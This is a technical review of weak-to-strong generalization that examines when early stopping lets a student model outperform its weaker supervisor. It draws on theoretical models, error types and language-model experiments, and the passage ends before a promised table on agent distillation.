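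To find how precisely an experimenter must time the stop, Oliveira and Paquette studied inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions. The components are then spherical harmonics, which are patterns on the sphere's surface grouped by degree. Degree-1 patterns are linear functions of the input, and patterns of higher degree are more intricate. A ReLU network of this kind has no components of odd degree above 1. The time the student takes to learn a component of degree k grows as d^(k+1). Ignoring constants, with d = 10, degree 2 takes about 1,000 units of time and degree 4 takes about 100,000.

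Suppose the target is a single degree-2 pattern and the supervisor's width is d⁷, so its error E is about 1/d⁵. Their formulas then give these results, leaving out constants and logarithms:

| Student trains long enough to learn | Approximate time | Student's error |
|---|---|---|
| Degree 1 | d² | About 1 |
| Degree 2 | d³ | E² |
| Degree 4 | d⁵ | E² |
| Degree 6 | d⁷ | E^1.4 |
| Degree 8 | d⁹ | E |

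If the student stops before learning degree 2, it misses the target. After learning degree 2, it can train for about d² times as long before its error is of a larger order than E². At degree 6, it has copied enough of the supervisor's errors to lose some of the improvement. By degree 8, it has passed the limit of the supervisor's capacity, and its error is of the same order as the supervisor's.

When the supervisor is closer to the limit of its capacity, the student has less room to train too long. If the supervisor's width is d³ instead of d⁷, that limit lies between degrees 2 and 4, and a student that trains long enough to learn degree 4 loses all of the improvement. Oliveira and Paquette simulated this case with d equal to 8, 16 and 28, and the simulated errors closely matched their formulas.

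### Targets with several components

A target with several components can require more than one stopping time. Suppose the target in the two-component example also contains 0.3 of a third component, which the supervisor reproduces correctly and the student learns at rate 0.1. At t = 2.7 the student has not yet learned most of this component. If it trains for longer, it also copies more of the false component, which it learns at the same rate. The best single stopping time is around t = 3.6, where the error is 0.067, more than three times the earlier minimum.

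Oliveira and Paquette give an example in which such a conflict rules out the best possible improvement. The supervisor has width d⁵, and the target is almost entirely of degree 2, with a small degree-4 part whose squared size is about 1/d⁵. The supervisor can represent both parts, and its error E is about 1/d³. If the target were either part alone, a student stopped at the right time would reach an error of E².

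When both parts are present, a student that stops before learning degree 4 misses the small part, which adds about 1/d⁵ to its error. By the time it has learned degree 4, it has also copied degree-4 errors caused by the supervisor's imperfect fit to the large degree-2 part, and these add about 1/d⁵ as well. The best achievable error is therefore of order 1/d⁵, which equals E^(5/3), while E² would be 1/d⁶. With d = 10 and constants ignored, the supervisor's error is 0.001 and the student's is 0.00001, ten times what it would be without the conflict.

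That is still a large improvement. Oliveira and Paquette prove that this kind of conflict can reduce the gain but never remove it, as long as the supervisor has the capacity to learn every component of the target. In that case, the student's error is of a smaller order than the supervisor's if training stops at any time after the student has learned the slowest target component and before it reaches the edge of the supervisor's capacity.

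Their second example does not meet that condition. The degree-4 part of the target has a squared size of about 1/d. The supervisor has width d³, which is too few units to represent degree 4, so its function contains almost none of this part. The student's function only ever contains a fraction of what is in the supervisor's, so the student cannot recover the degree-4 part at any stopping time.

The supervisor's error is about 1/d. Some of it comes from the missing degree-4 part and some from imperfections on degree 2, and early stopping can remove only the latter. If the two were equal, stopping at the best time would halve the error. It would still only halve it with far more dimensions, whereas in the earlier examples the gain keeps growing with dimension. An experimenter could not tell which case applied from the supervisor's error alone, because a supervisor can have a small error and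 still lack a component completely if that component is a small part of the target.

### Assumptions behind the formulas

For some of these results, Oliveira and Paquette approximate the features of a ReLU network, which are not normally distributed, with normally distributed ones that have the same averages and correlations. They assume that the errors of the real network approach the calculated ones as d grows, a property called Gaussian universality. Their simulations support this assumption, but only up to 28 dimensions. They also expect a student of finite width to behave like an infinitely wide one once it is wide enough, but have not worked out how wide that is.

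Training on the whole distribution matters more for applying the results, because a student with finite data may not need to stop early. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) shows that a shortage of weak labels or a narrower student can itself filter out some of the supervisor's errors. Short runs can also have this filtering effect outside random-feature models. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) proves for linear regression that a student that trains for fewer steps can filter out its supervisor's noise on slow components.

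The formulas cannot give a stopping time for a language model because they require the rate of every component and how much of it is in the target and in the supervisor's function. If the target were known, the supervisor would be unnecessary. Fine-tuning also changes a model's internal features, so the components and their rates can change during training.

### Keeping what the student already knows

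A pretrained student, unlike one that starts from zero, has earlier abilities to lose, which may be another reason to stop early. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this case in a two-layer network whose first layer changes during training. The network is a reward model, which scores a chatbot's replies. The correct score is a sum of parts, one for each of several tasks, and each part depends on a single direction in the input, called its feature.

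The student has a separate group of units for each task. Pretraining has narrowed the search for the target task's feature to a subspace of dimension s but has not found the feature. The supervisor has learned only the target task. The student draws inputs mostly from that task's subspace, and the supervisor scores them.

Awano and Suzuki proved that after roughly s^(3/2) steps, a fixed share of the units for the target task point almost exactly along the right feature. The units for the other tasks keep nearly all of their alignment with their own features if each of those tasks has sufficiently more units than the target task or counts for sufficiently less in the total score. The guarantee holds at the step where the training algorithm ends, and they say it theoretically justifies early stopping.

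The proof shows that a run of this length does little damage, but not that a longer run would do more. The simulation doesn't settle whether it would either. It used two tasks, 1,024 input dimensions and a correlation of 0.3 between the two features. Over 10,000 steps, the target units that started with enough alignment and suitable output weights reached an alignment of about 0.95, while the units for the other task stayed at about 1.0.

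Forgetting did appear when they trained the same kind of student on correct scores by ordinary fine-tuning. The second task's units reached an alignment of about 0.8 with the first task's feature before the first task's own units had converged. That run lasted 20 million steps, but it also drew its inputs from all directions and used the scores without the transformation applied in the other run, so we can't tell how much of the forgetting came from longer training.

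The analysis covers only the first layer. Awano and Suzuki point out that fitting the output weights to the supervisor's scores would push the weights for the other tasks towards zero, because the scores contain no information about those tasks. The student would keep the features but stop using them. If the weights shrank gradually, stopping early could limit the loss, but Awano and Suzuki instead propose penalizing movement of the output layer away from its pretrained state.

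## Judging whether the data and the errors call for early stopping

Early stopping helps only if longer training would make the student worse, and often it would not. Some students fit every one of the supervisor's labels and still end up far more accurate than the supervisor. Others copy the supervisor's mistakes almost from the first step, so no checkpoint is much better than the last one. Accuracy rises and then falls when the student can learn the supervisor's errors but learns them later than the correct answers. Whether this happens depends mainly on how many weak labels the student trains on and what kind of errors they contain.

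### A supervisor that guesses on hard items

In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun built a classification task in which changing only the number of weak labels changes the outcome. Each item has three parts, like patches of an image. Two contain signals that indicate the correct label, and the third is random noise. A signal can be easy or hard to learn. In a picture of a dog, the face might be an easy signal and the tail, which covers few pixels, a hard one. Some items have only easy signals, some only hard ones, and mixed items have one of each.

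The supervisor is a linear model that multiplies every patch by the same weights and adds up the results. The hard signals for a given label come in two opposite versions, ν and −ν, so weights that favour the correct label for one version favour the wrong label for the other. Whatever its weights, the supervisor is therefore right exactly half the time on items with only hard signals. It learns the easy signals well and labels nearly all the other items correctly. If 30% of items have only hard signals, about 15% of its labels are wrong.

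The student is a two-layer network of ReLU units, some of which can respond to ν and others to −ν, so it could in principle classify every item correctly. It learns to associate the hard signals with the correct labels from the mixed items, which the supervisor labels correctly because of the easy signal. It can then apply the hard signals to items on which the supervisor only guessed. This requires enough mixed items, and the theorems assume that they outnumber the hard-only items by a sufficiently large factor.

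In the random feature networks of Oliveira and Paquette, the supervisor's labels contain no information about a component that the supervisor cannot represent, so the student cannot recover it. In the task of Oh, Song and Yun, however, the cue that the supervisor misses often appears next to one that it uses, so the labels contain information about the missed cue.

### Few, more and many weak labels

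The student can reproduce a weak label by learning signals, which recur across items, or by memorizing the noise patch, which is unique to each item. With few labels, memorization dominates. Oh, Song and Yun proved that the student then fits all its weak labels, and that its accuracy on new items depends on the size of

n p² ‖ν‖⁴ / (σ⁴ d)

where n is the number of weak labels, p the share of mixed items, ‖ν‖ the strength of the hard signals, σ the strength of the noise and d the number of dimensions in a patch. Below a certain constant, the student is wrong on at least 12% as many items as there are hard-only items, a result called harmful overfitting. Above a somewhat larger constant, its error is close to zero even though it has fitted every wrong label, which is benign overfitting. A hard signal that is half as strong requires 16 times as many labels to reach the same value.

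With abundant labels, the signals recur so often that the student learns them before it memorizes much noise. Oh, Song and Yun proved that there is then an early stopping time at which the student predicts the correct label for every training item, including the wrongly labelled ones, and is almost always right on new items. The theorem covers only the student that stops at that time, and they have observed the later fall in accuracy in simulation but not proved it. They explain the fall by the gradient argument that once the student has learned the correctly labelled items, these contribute little to the gradient, and the wrongly labelled hard-only items dominate it.

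In the simulation, 40% of items had only easy signals, 30% had only hard ones and 30% were mixed. The supervisor trained on 5,000 correct labels and reached 85.1% accuracy. Three students then trained on different numbers of its labels:

| Weak labels | Epochs | Early in training | By the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 2,000 | Training accuracy rises faster than test accuracy | All weak labels fitted, test accuracy close to the supervisor's |
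| 2,000 | 2,000 | Training accuracy rises faster than test accuracy | Test accuracy above the supervisor's |
| 20,000 | 10,000 | Test accuracy rises faster and comes close to 100% | Test accuracy falls as the student fits more weak labels |

Training accuracy here means agreement with the weak labels, and test accuracy means true accuracy. The expression above is about 0.5 for 75 labels and 14 for 2,000, which fits the theorem. But the theorem doesn't give the values of the constants, so nobody could have used it to predict the result.

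Stopping early would have been a mistake with 2,000 labels, because true accuracy was still rising, but it was essential with 20,000. The student trained on 20,000 labels matched only about 85% of them when its true accuracy peaked, because it disagreed with nearly all the wrong ones. An experimenter who looked only at training accuracy would have thought it needed more training.

The supervisor's seemingly random guesses in this task follow a rule that the student can represent. When a hard-only item contains both ν and −ν, the two cancel in the supervisor's sum, so the supervisor's answer depends entirely on the noise patch. With enough examples, the student could learn this rule and apply it to new items, which may be why its accuracy can fall back to the supervisor's level.

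Oh, Song and Yun also tested the effect of the number of labels on real images. They dimmed the MNIST digits 4 to 9 to 2% of their brightness to make them hard signals, and replaced the border of each image with noise. They then joined pairs of digits that were both even or both odd, and the task was to tell even pairs from odd ones. The supervisor was a network with one hidden layer, trained on 500 items. The student was a larger convolutional network, which trained for 300 epochs. The table gives the average accuracy over five runs, with the standard deviation in brackets:

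| Weak labels | Supervisor (%) | Student (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.06 (0.45) | 84.62 (3.95) | −1.44 |
| 1,000 | 85.93 (0.13) | 88.34 (1.28) | +2.41 |
| 1,500 | 86.42 (1.50) | 88.46 (2.85) | +2.04 |
| 2,000 | 86.69 (0.52) | 87.44 (2.73) | +0.75 |
| 2,500 | 85.86 (1.39) | 86.55 (1.22) | +0.69 |

The gain rises and then shrinks, as the theory predicts, but the evidence is weak. Only the gain at 1,000 labels clearly exceeds the noise, with a standard error of about 0.6 points. The decline between 1,000 and 2,500 labels is 1.7 points, with a standard error of about 1 point. The table also has no results from earlier in training, so it doesn't show whether early stopping would have prevented the loss of accuracy with more labels.

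### Students that fit every label and still generalize

Wu and Sahai (2025) proved a more extreme version of benign overfitting in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, where the supervisor's accuracy approaches 50%, no better than guessing. The student is a linear classifier with the smallest weights that reproduce every weak label exactly, the solution gradient descent from zero reaches if it runs long enough. Although the student could represent the supervisor's rule perfectly, its accuracy on new items approaches 100% with enough weak labels.

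The student's output on a new item is λ times the true signal plus independent noise, and its accuracy is

1/2 + arctan(λ)/π

This is 53% when λ is 0.1, 75% when it is 1 and 97% when it is 10. Adding weak labels raises λ because the true signal builds up along one prominent direction in the student's features, while the errors spread thinly over very many others.

In one setting that meets the theorem's conditions, the threshold is about 250 weak labels. The supervisor has 100 correct labels and 10,000 features, and the direction that determines the label has about 4 times the variance of an ordinary feature. The student has a million features, and the same direction has about 1,000 times the variance of an ordinary feature. The theorem describes what happens as all these numbers grow together, so 250 is an illustration and not a prediction for a real dataset.

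The result depends on the student having many more features than labels. Wu and Sahai expect, but do not prove, that a student trained by gradient descent will imitate its supervisor once the weak labels far outnumber its features. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* proves this for a linear student with the same features as its supervisor. If the inputs have p dimensions, p weak labels are enough to make the student an exact copy of its supervisor.

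With fewer labels, say m, the student's weights can use only m directions. The student keeps part of the supervisor's function in every direction, and on average it keeps more where the inputs vary more. If much of the supervisor's noise lies where the inputs vary little, the student loses more of the noise than of the signal and becomes more accurate than the supervisor, even though it trains to convergence. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, it loses the same proportion of both and gains nothing. The values of m that produce an improvement can form a single range or two separate ones. The paper also cites experiments by Busbridge and colleagues (2025) with language models, in which adding supervisor labels eventually drove the student's advantage towards zero.

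A language model has far more weights than any fine-tuning set has labels, but the number of weights is a poor guide to whether the model can copy those labels exactly, because fine-tuning may effectively use only a small number of directions. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) builds its model of fine-tuning on the assumption that it does.

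Large networks trained on random errors may not need early stopping either. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) trained image classifiers on 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs with correct labels and 1,400 cars randomly labelled as cats or dogs. Smaller and shallower networks became worse at telling cats from dogs as they fitted the car labels. Larger and deeper convolutional networks were most accurate after they had fitted all the car labels, and lost little accuracy afterwards. The same happened when the random labels were on cats and dogs instead of cars. The small addition models of Du and colleagues also kept their accuracy on new problems while memorizing wrong sums.

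To find out when this is possible, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová solved a simpler model in which one part of the learner picks up the shared rule, with strength μ₁, and another part can fit individual labels, with strength μ⋆. If a fraction ε of the labels is random, stopping early helps only when

μ₁/μ⋆ > 1 / √(π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1)

The right-hand side is 1.03 when 10% of labels are random and 0.55 when 40% are, so early stopping helps more kinds of learner when the labels are noisier. The number of training items doesn't affect this threshold, but it affects how much a learner loses by training too long. A learner with plenty of capacity for individual labels needs early stopping less, because it can fit the wrong ones without disturbing the shared rule. Private features had the same effect in the worked example on gradients. In one plotted case, the learner lost a few tenths of a percentage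 point by training to the end.

Early stopping still has a proven advantage in some settings. *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification* (2026) shows that a linear classifier separating two overlapping clouds of points can need substantially fewer training items if it stops early than if it fits every label. The proof shows that a good stopping time exists, but that time depends on unknown properties of the data, and the proof doesn't give a way to find it.

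### Equally accurate labels with different errors

Burns and colleagues tested directly how much the kind of error matters. For each of several language datasets, they started from the correct labels and flipped enough of them to match the error rate of a real weak supervisor. They chose which labels to flip in five ways:

- at random
- on the longest questions
- on the shortest questions
- on the questions where the ceiling model was least confident
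- on the questions where the ceiling model was most confidently correct

They then compared these labels with those of the real supervisor. Although all six sets were equally accurate, the resulting PGR varied enormously, and so did the course of training:

| Wrong labels | Typical course of training |
|---|---|
| Real supervisor's errors | The student often generalizes at first, then learns the errors |
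| Longest questions | The student learns the errors much faster |
| Random | The student often improves throughout and does not learn the errors |

Only the real supervisor's errors produced the pattern that early stopping is meant for. When the errors fall on long questions, a student can detect a question's length almost immediately and then only has to learn to reverse its answers on the long ones, which leaves little time to stop. With random errors, stopping early would often have lowered accuracy.

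In their experiment with linear classifiers, Burns and colleagues found that students copied systematic errors but not random ones. They also combined the two kinds of error by randomly flipping some of the labels from a supervisor that used 300 features. A student with access to all the features ended up about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips, having removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

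With the supervisor's verdict in every prompt, average PGR was 0.002 ± 0.003. An extra loss term that reinforces the student's own confident answers raised it only to 0.046 ± 0.108, compared with about 0.8 on the original tasks. The student can copy the supervisor from one word in the prompt, so it probably learns to do so within a few steps, too soon for early stopping to help.

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) found a similar contrast in language models trained from scratch. Each mathematics problem appeared twice in the training text, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov measured the probability the model gave to the correct solution as a share of the total it gave to that solution and all the wrong ones the error generator could have produced. A model that reproduced the frequencies in its training text would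 score 50%.

A model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0% when the errors were random and 48.8% when they came from one consistent false rule. Smaller models did no better with the false rule. Larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, showed the effect of predictability more directly. Their score fell from about 55% to about 43% when they could learn which wrong answer the training text would use for a given problem, although the set of possible wrong answers stayed the same.

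The contrast has exceptions. Models with 26 million parameters or fewer did not favour the correct solution even when the errors were random, and the 86-million-parameter model scored 55.6% when a false rule altered only the first multiplication in a problem. The models were not pretrained, so the experiment shows which errors training tends to filter out, but not when a pretrained student would start to copy errors.

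Random errors can be more harmful than other kinds. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) compared labels that a model had generated itself with randomly altered labels of the same accuracy. When the researchers put many labelled examples into the prompt instead of fine-tuning the model, the randomly altered labels gave substantially worse results. They suspect that the model's own labels fit its understanding of the task better. A weaker supervisor's labels may not have that advantage.

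### Filtered and inherited errors

"Random" and "systematic" describe the supervisor's errors, but the student's accuracy depends on which of those errors it reproduces. For the linear student of Li and Cai, which inherits the errors that it can represent and filters out the rest, two equations make this exact:

student's error = floor + inherited error

improvement over the supervisor = filtered error − floor

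The floor is the error the student would have if it trained on correct labels. Suppose the floor is 2 and the supervisor's error is 5. If the student inherits 1 of the supervisor's 5 and filters out the rest, its error is 3, which is 2 lower than the supervisor's. If it inherits 4, its error is 6, and using the supervisor directly would have been better.

Training time affects how much of the supervisor's error the student inherits. *What Makes a Strong Model?* finds that the student inherits the error one-to-one within the part of the input space it has already learned. A student that stops sooner has learned less of that space, so it filters out more of the error but also misses more of the correct answer. Stopping early is worthwhile only while the extra error filtered out is larger than the part of the correct answer lost. It filters out nothing more if the student could never represent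 the error, and it loses both together if the student learns the error as fast as the correct answer.

A single supervisor can make errors of both kinds. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) examined a model that had learned to mark names in text from the labels of a large language model. For each type of mistake that the fine-tuned model made on test sentences, the study counted how often the language model had also made an error in the same place:

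| Mistake by the fine-tuned model | Language model also wrong there |
|---|---|
| Marked only part of a name, or too much | 81.1% |
| Missed a name | 78.9% |
| Marked something that was not a name | 63.4% |
| Gave a name the wrong type | 55.1% |

The fine-tuned model seems to have inherited most of its errors in missing or partly marking names, while nearly half of the wrong types it assigned were its own errors. These shares may overstate how much it copied, because both models may have independently got some hard sentences wrong. The language model was also not a weak supervisor in the usual sense. Still, the differences between kinds of error suggest that an overall error rate obscures much of what the student will inherit.

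An experimenter cannot learn from weak labels alone how the error divides, however many labels there are. Li and Cai give an example of two cases in which the inputs, the supervisor's labels and the trained student are identical, and only the correct answers differ. The student's error is higher than the supervisor's in one case (4.25 against 3.25) and lower in the other (8.25 against 11.25). Without correct labels, an experimenter cannot tell whether training the student helped or did damage.

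In Li and Cai's simulations, about 100 correct labels were enough to tell whether a student had improved on its supervisor, with a 10% chance of error. Detecting an improvement half as large takes about four times as many labels.

Inherited errors can also come from a mismatch between the supervisor's training data and the student's. Liu, Dong and Lei use the example of telling cows from camels, where most cows stand in pastures and most camels in deserts. A supervisor that has seen few exceptions may rely partly on the background. If exceptions are equally common among the items it labels for the student, the student in their model always outperforms it once there are enough weak labels. If exceptions are more or less common there, the student can fail to improve even with unlimited weak labels, and its advantage tends to shrink as the difference grows. Their experiments with real image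 datasets supported this. The result shows that collecting more weak labels may not help, but it doesn't show whether stopping sooner would, because the student in their model trains to convergence.

### Checks before relying on early stopping

Most of these checks need a random sample of items with correct labels, ideally a few hundred.

1. **Sort the supervisor's mistakes by kind.** A mistake that affects only 1% of the weak labels can be common enough for the student to learn, but a sample of 300 items would contain only about three examples of it. Even a small cluster of similar mistakes is therefore worth following up.

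2. **Try to predict the mistakes.** Train a simple classifier to predict from the input where the supervisor is wrong, and test it on other items in the sample. If it succeeds using something as obvious as length, the student will probably copy the mistakes too early for stopping to help. If it fails, the student may still find a pattern that the classifier could not.

3. **Compare the two sets of inputs.** Check whether unusual kinds of item are about as common among the items that the supervisor labels as they were in its own training data. This check needs no correct labels.

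4. **Vary the number of weak labels.** Train students to the end on a tenth, a third and all of the labels. If final accuracy falls as the number grows, the student is probably learning the supervisor's errors, and early stopping is worth testing. If accuracy is still rising, there is less reason to stop early.

5. **Measure agreement on new items.** If the student matches the weak labels much more often on its training items than on new ones, it has memorized individual labels. High agreement on both limits what it can have gained: a student that agrees with its supervisor on 95% of new items can be at most 5 points more accurate.

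6. **Look for an actual fall.** Save checkpoints during one long run and test them all on the sample. With 400 items, an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of 2 points, so a drop of a point or two may be noise. Comparing two checkpoints item by item is more precise, because only the items on which their answers differ affect the result.

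## How much stopping early gained in language-model experiments

In Burns and colleagues' language-model experiments, stopping at the best point typically added 5 to 15 points of PGR, but finding that point required correct labels. Choosing that point with the supervisor's labels instead, which an experimenter could do in practice, seems to have added about 5 points. Later studies confirm that students can get worse with longer training, but few measured how much a better stopping point would have helped.

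### The original measurements

Burns and colleagues used 22 language datasets, chess puzzles in which the student had to name the best move, and reward modelling, which means predicting which chatbot replies raters prefer. To see what perfectly timed stopping could achieve, they tested checkpoints against the correct test labels and took the best one. They call this cheating because those labels would not exist in the situation they are studying.

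| Task | Training | Stopping rule in the main results | Gain from stopping on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | 2 epochs, batches of 32 | On weak labels | About 15 points of PGR over the last checkpoint, and 10 over stopping on weak labels |
| Reward modelling | 1 epoch, batches of 220 | None | About 5 points of PGR over the last checkpoint |
| Chess puzzles | 5 epochs, batches of 32 | None | Not reported |

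If stopping at the ideal time beats using the last checkpoint by 15 points and beats stopping based on weak labels by 10, then stopping based on weak labels should beat using the last checkpoint by about 5. But if both figures are rounded to the nearest 5, the true difference could be anywhere from 0 to 10.

The figures also come from medians over all pairs of models and all datasets, and a difference between medians is not the gain in a typical run. Suppose three runs end with PGRs of 20, 50 and 60, and stopping on weak labels raises the first to 55 and leaves the others unchanged. The median rises from 50 to 55, although two runs gain nothing and the third gains 35.

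Timing matters most for pairs with a large weak-strong gap. Among these pairs, Burns and colleagues found that stopping on true labels beat stopping on weak labels, the usable method, by about 15 points. The 15 points in the table are instead the gain over not stopping at all, across all pairs. Adding a loss term that reinforces the student's own confident answers reduced the advantage of stopping on true labels to about 5 points.

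In the main results, GPT-4 recovered about half the gap on language tasks under a GPT-2-level supervisor, and its training already used early stopping based on weak labels. Stopping at the best point might therefore add about 10 percentage points to results of this kind, but not 15. The reward-modelling students had no stopping rule and typically recovered about 10% of the gap, so 5 more points would increase their recovery by half.

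The chess results also come from the end of training, after five passes over the same puzzles. Some strong students with very weak supervisors ended up solving fewer puzzles than the same model without fine-tuning. The comparison doesn't show whether these students improved at first, so we don't know whether stopping partway through training would have been better than not fine-tuning at all.

In reward modelling, Burns and colleagues combined early stopping with generative fine-tuning. Before training on weak labels, the student learned to predict the text of the conversations and the candidate replies, without seeing which replies the raters preferred. This extra training raised PGR by about 10 to 20 points, measured against a ceiling model given the same training. When they also used true labels to decide when to stop, PGR reached about 30 to 40%.

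That is roughly the sum of the separate figures: 10 for ordinary fine-tuning, 5 for stopping and 10 to 20 for the extra training. If generative fine-tuning had worked by preventing the student from copying errors, early stopping should have added less on top of it. More likely, generative fine-tuning made the task easier to learn from flawed labels. The researchers caution that some of the replies may have come from humans or stronger models, so the extra training could have leaked some information about what a good reply looks like.

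### Noise in the best checkpoint

Measured accuracy depends partly on chance, and picking the highest of many checkpoints favours the lucky ones, so the best checkpoint usually looks better than it is. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their best accuracies may be slightly too high for this reason.

With 1,000 test items and a true accuracy of 70%, the standard error is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) = 0.0145

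or about 1.4 points. The highest of ten independent readings is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value. If ten checkpoints are all exactly 70% accurate, the best one will therefore appear to be about 72.2% accurate. On a gap of 20 points between supervisor and ceiling, those 2.2 points are 11 points of PGR, in a run where stopping early gained nothing.

In practice the excess is smaller, because all the checkpoints answer the same test items and much of their luck is shared. Only items that one checkpoint gets right and another gets wrong can change their order. If any two checkpoints differ on a share d of n items, the term under the square root becomes d / 2n:

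| Test items | Excess accuracy of the best of 10 | Excess PGR on a 20-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Separate items for each checkpoint | 2.2 points | 11 points |
| Same items, any two checkpoints differ on 10% | 1.1 points | 5 points |
| Same items, any two checkpoints differ on 4% | 0.7 points | 3 points |

These are worst cases in one respect, since they assume that all ten checkpoints are equally good. If one is clearly better than the rest, luck has less influence on which one is selected. Four times as many test items would also halve the excess.

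Averaging over many runs does not remove this bias, because it has the same sign in every run. Error bars that show the spread between runs don't include it either. A simple remedy is to split the correctly labelled items in two, choose the checkpoint on one half and measure its accuracy on the other.

The bias probably makes Burns and colleagues' 15-point and 10-point gains on language tasks somewhat too high, because both involve the checkpoint with the best test score. It has less effect on the implied 5-point gain from stopping on weak labels, because it mostly cancels when we subtract one gain from the other. Burns and colleagues chose the stopping checkpoint using separate items with weak labels, so a lucky test score could not influence the choice, and using the last checkpoint involves no choice.

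Noise of this size could in principle produce the whole 5-point gain in reward modelling, but it would not explain how the effect of stopping early varies between model pairs. A small gap between supervisor and ceiling magnifies noise, so a gain that was only noise should look largest for closely matched models. Burns and colleagues found the opposite, with accuracy mostly rising throughout the epoch for small weak-strong gaps and falling partway through for large ones. I therefore expect that the late fall is real, even if its exact size is doubtful.

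### Errors the student would have made anyway

A student's accuracy can fall for reasons other than copying its supervisor, so Burns and colleagues sought more direct evidence by measuring how often the two gave the same answer on test items. When students were trained without special precautions, this agreement was consistently high, and in many cases noticeably higher than the supervisors' own accuracy.

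On yes-or-no questions, agreement at that level has a precise meaning. If the supervisor's accuracy is w, the student's is s, and both are wrong on a share e of the items, then

agreement = s + w − 1 + 2e

The student can agree with the supervisor more often than the supervisor is right only if more than half of the student's errors fall on items that the supervisor also gets wrong. For example, if the supervisor is right on 60% of items, the student is right on 70%, and they agree on 76%, then both are wrong on 23%. The student is wrong on 30% of items, so it shares about three-quarters of its errors with the supervisor.

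But the student may not have copied all of those errors. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so any mistake the student makes on a question the supervisor got wrong counts as agreement. Some questions are hard for both models, and two models trained only on correct labels would also share some errors.

The ceiling model has never seen the supervisor's labels, so its errors provide a baseline for the student's. Suppose the supervisor is wrong on 400 of 1,000 items, the student repeats the wrong answer on 240 of those, and the ceiling model is also wrong on 150 of them. Training on weak labels then adds a net of only about 90 errors on those items. Burns and colleagues plotted agreement with the supervisor for students trained on weak labels but not for the ceiling model, so their plots can't separate errors caused by the weak labels from errors the student would have made anyway.

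Another baseline is the student before it trains on any weak labels, when any similarity to its supervisor cannot come from copying. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measures this similarity for 12 pairs of open models on 15 of the original language tasks, with supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters and students of 7 to 9 billion.

Comparing one student at two checkpoints is a more useful way to judge early stopping. The questions are equally difficult at both, so difficulty can't explain why the student later fails questions it used to answer correctly. If it starts failing mostly questions that the supervisor also gets wrong, and still correctly answers those that the supervisor gets right, it has probably learned the supervisor's errors. If it starts failing both kinds at similar rates, something else is damaging it, and a different supervisor might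 not help.

### Experiments with open models

*Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest evidence from open models that student performance can fall late in training. The models had to identify which of two replies to a prompt people had judged less harmful. The supervisors were Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Base, the smallest models in their families, and the students were three larger models from each family. The supervisor trained on 4,000 comparisons, the student trained on the supervisor's labels for another 4,000, and a third set of 4,000 was used for testing.

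In their main experiments, the researchers trained the students for only one epoch to avoid overfitting. When they trained for more epochs, the larger Pythia students became less accurate and moved towards their supervisor's accuracy of 92.45%. The GPT-2 family showed a similar trend, and its largest model, GPT-2-XL, fell below its supervisor's 90.95%.

Yao and colleagues explain the general trend with a theorem. It measures error and disagreement by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and shows that

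supervisor's error − C√D ≤ student's error ≤ supervisor's error + C√D

where D is the disagreement between student and supervisor and C is a constant. Training on weak labels reduces D, so the range closes around the supervisor's error from both sides.

The theorem also allows the student to end up slightly worse than its supervisor, as GPT-2-XL did. The researchers attribute this to a powerful model overfitting the weak labels. Copying can't fully explain the result, because a perfect copy of the supervisor would have scored exactly 90.95%. GPT-2-XL must have made some errors that its supervisor did not, and memorizing individual labels over several passes through the same 4,000 items is a plausible cause.

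In these experiments, longer training lowered the students' accuracy but also their calibration error, so their stated confidence more closely matched how often they were right. The small supervisors were well calibrated, and the students picked up their calibration along with their errors. Stopping early might therefore leave an experimenter with less reliable probabilities.

These results confirm the direction of the effect but are weak evidence of its size in PGR, because the supervisors were already more than 90% accurate. That left a small gap to the ceiling, and a smaller gap makes PGR more sensitive to noise.

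EleutherAI found positive PGR on all 21 datasets where there was a gap to recover, but its experiment cannot show how much early stopping contributed. It trained for three epochs and always chose when to stop the student by its score on held-out weak labels, without comparing the result with a full run. The score was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the model ranks a random positive item above a random negative one. A student's AUC can improve while its yes-or-no answers stay the same, so gains in AUC are not directly comparable with those of Burns and colleagues.

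Final scores can't show whether a student got worse late in training, either. Shi and colleagues attribute the low PGR of ordinary weak-to-strong training on mathematics problems to overfitting on wrong labels. Their Llama 3 student recovered only about 7% of the gap on GSM8K before they cleaned the data. It could have reached a much higher PGR partway through training and then declined, or it could never have done better than 7%. Cleaner labels would help in both cases, but early stopping would help only in the first.

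### Agents that overtake their teacher and fall back

*Beyond the Teacher* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed account of a rise and fall in student performance, using AI agents, which complete tasks over many steps. It studied on-policy distillation, in which the student attempts a task itself and then trains to match the teacher's probabilities for each token along the way. In 9 of 11 runs, across several versions of the method, the student overtook its teacher partway through training and then lost ground. The researchers call this pattern distillation overshoot.

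The teachers in this study had greater underlying capability than their students, the reverse of weak-to-strong training. Qwen3.5-27B taught a model with 2 billion parameters, and Gemma-4-31B taught the much smaller Gemma-4-E4B. Each teacher also succeeded far more often than its student at the start, though that can happen in weak-to-strong training too, when the supervisor has been fine-tuned on the task and the student has not.

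The table gives success rates in per cent on the benchmarks ALFWorld (household tasks described in text), WebShop (online shopping) and ScienceWorld (simulated science experiments). "First dip" means stopping when success on the training tasks first declines. The last column gives the final result of a remedy that Zhong and colleagues propose.

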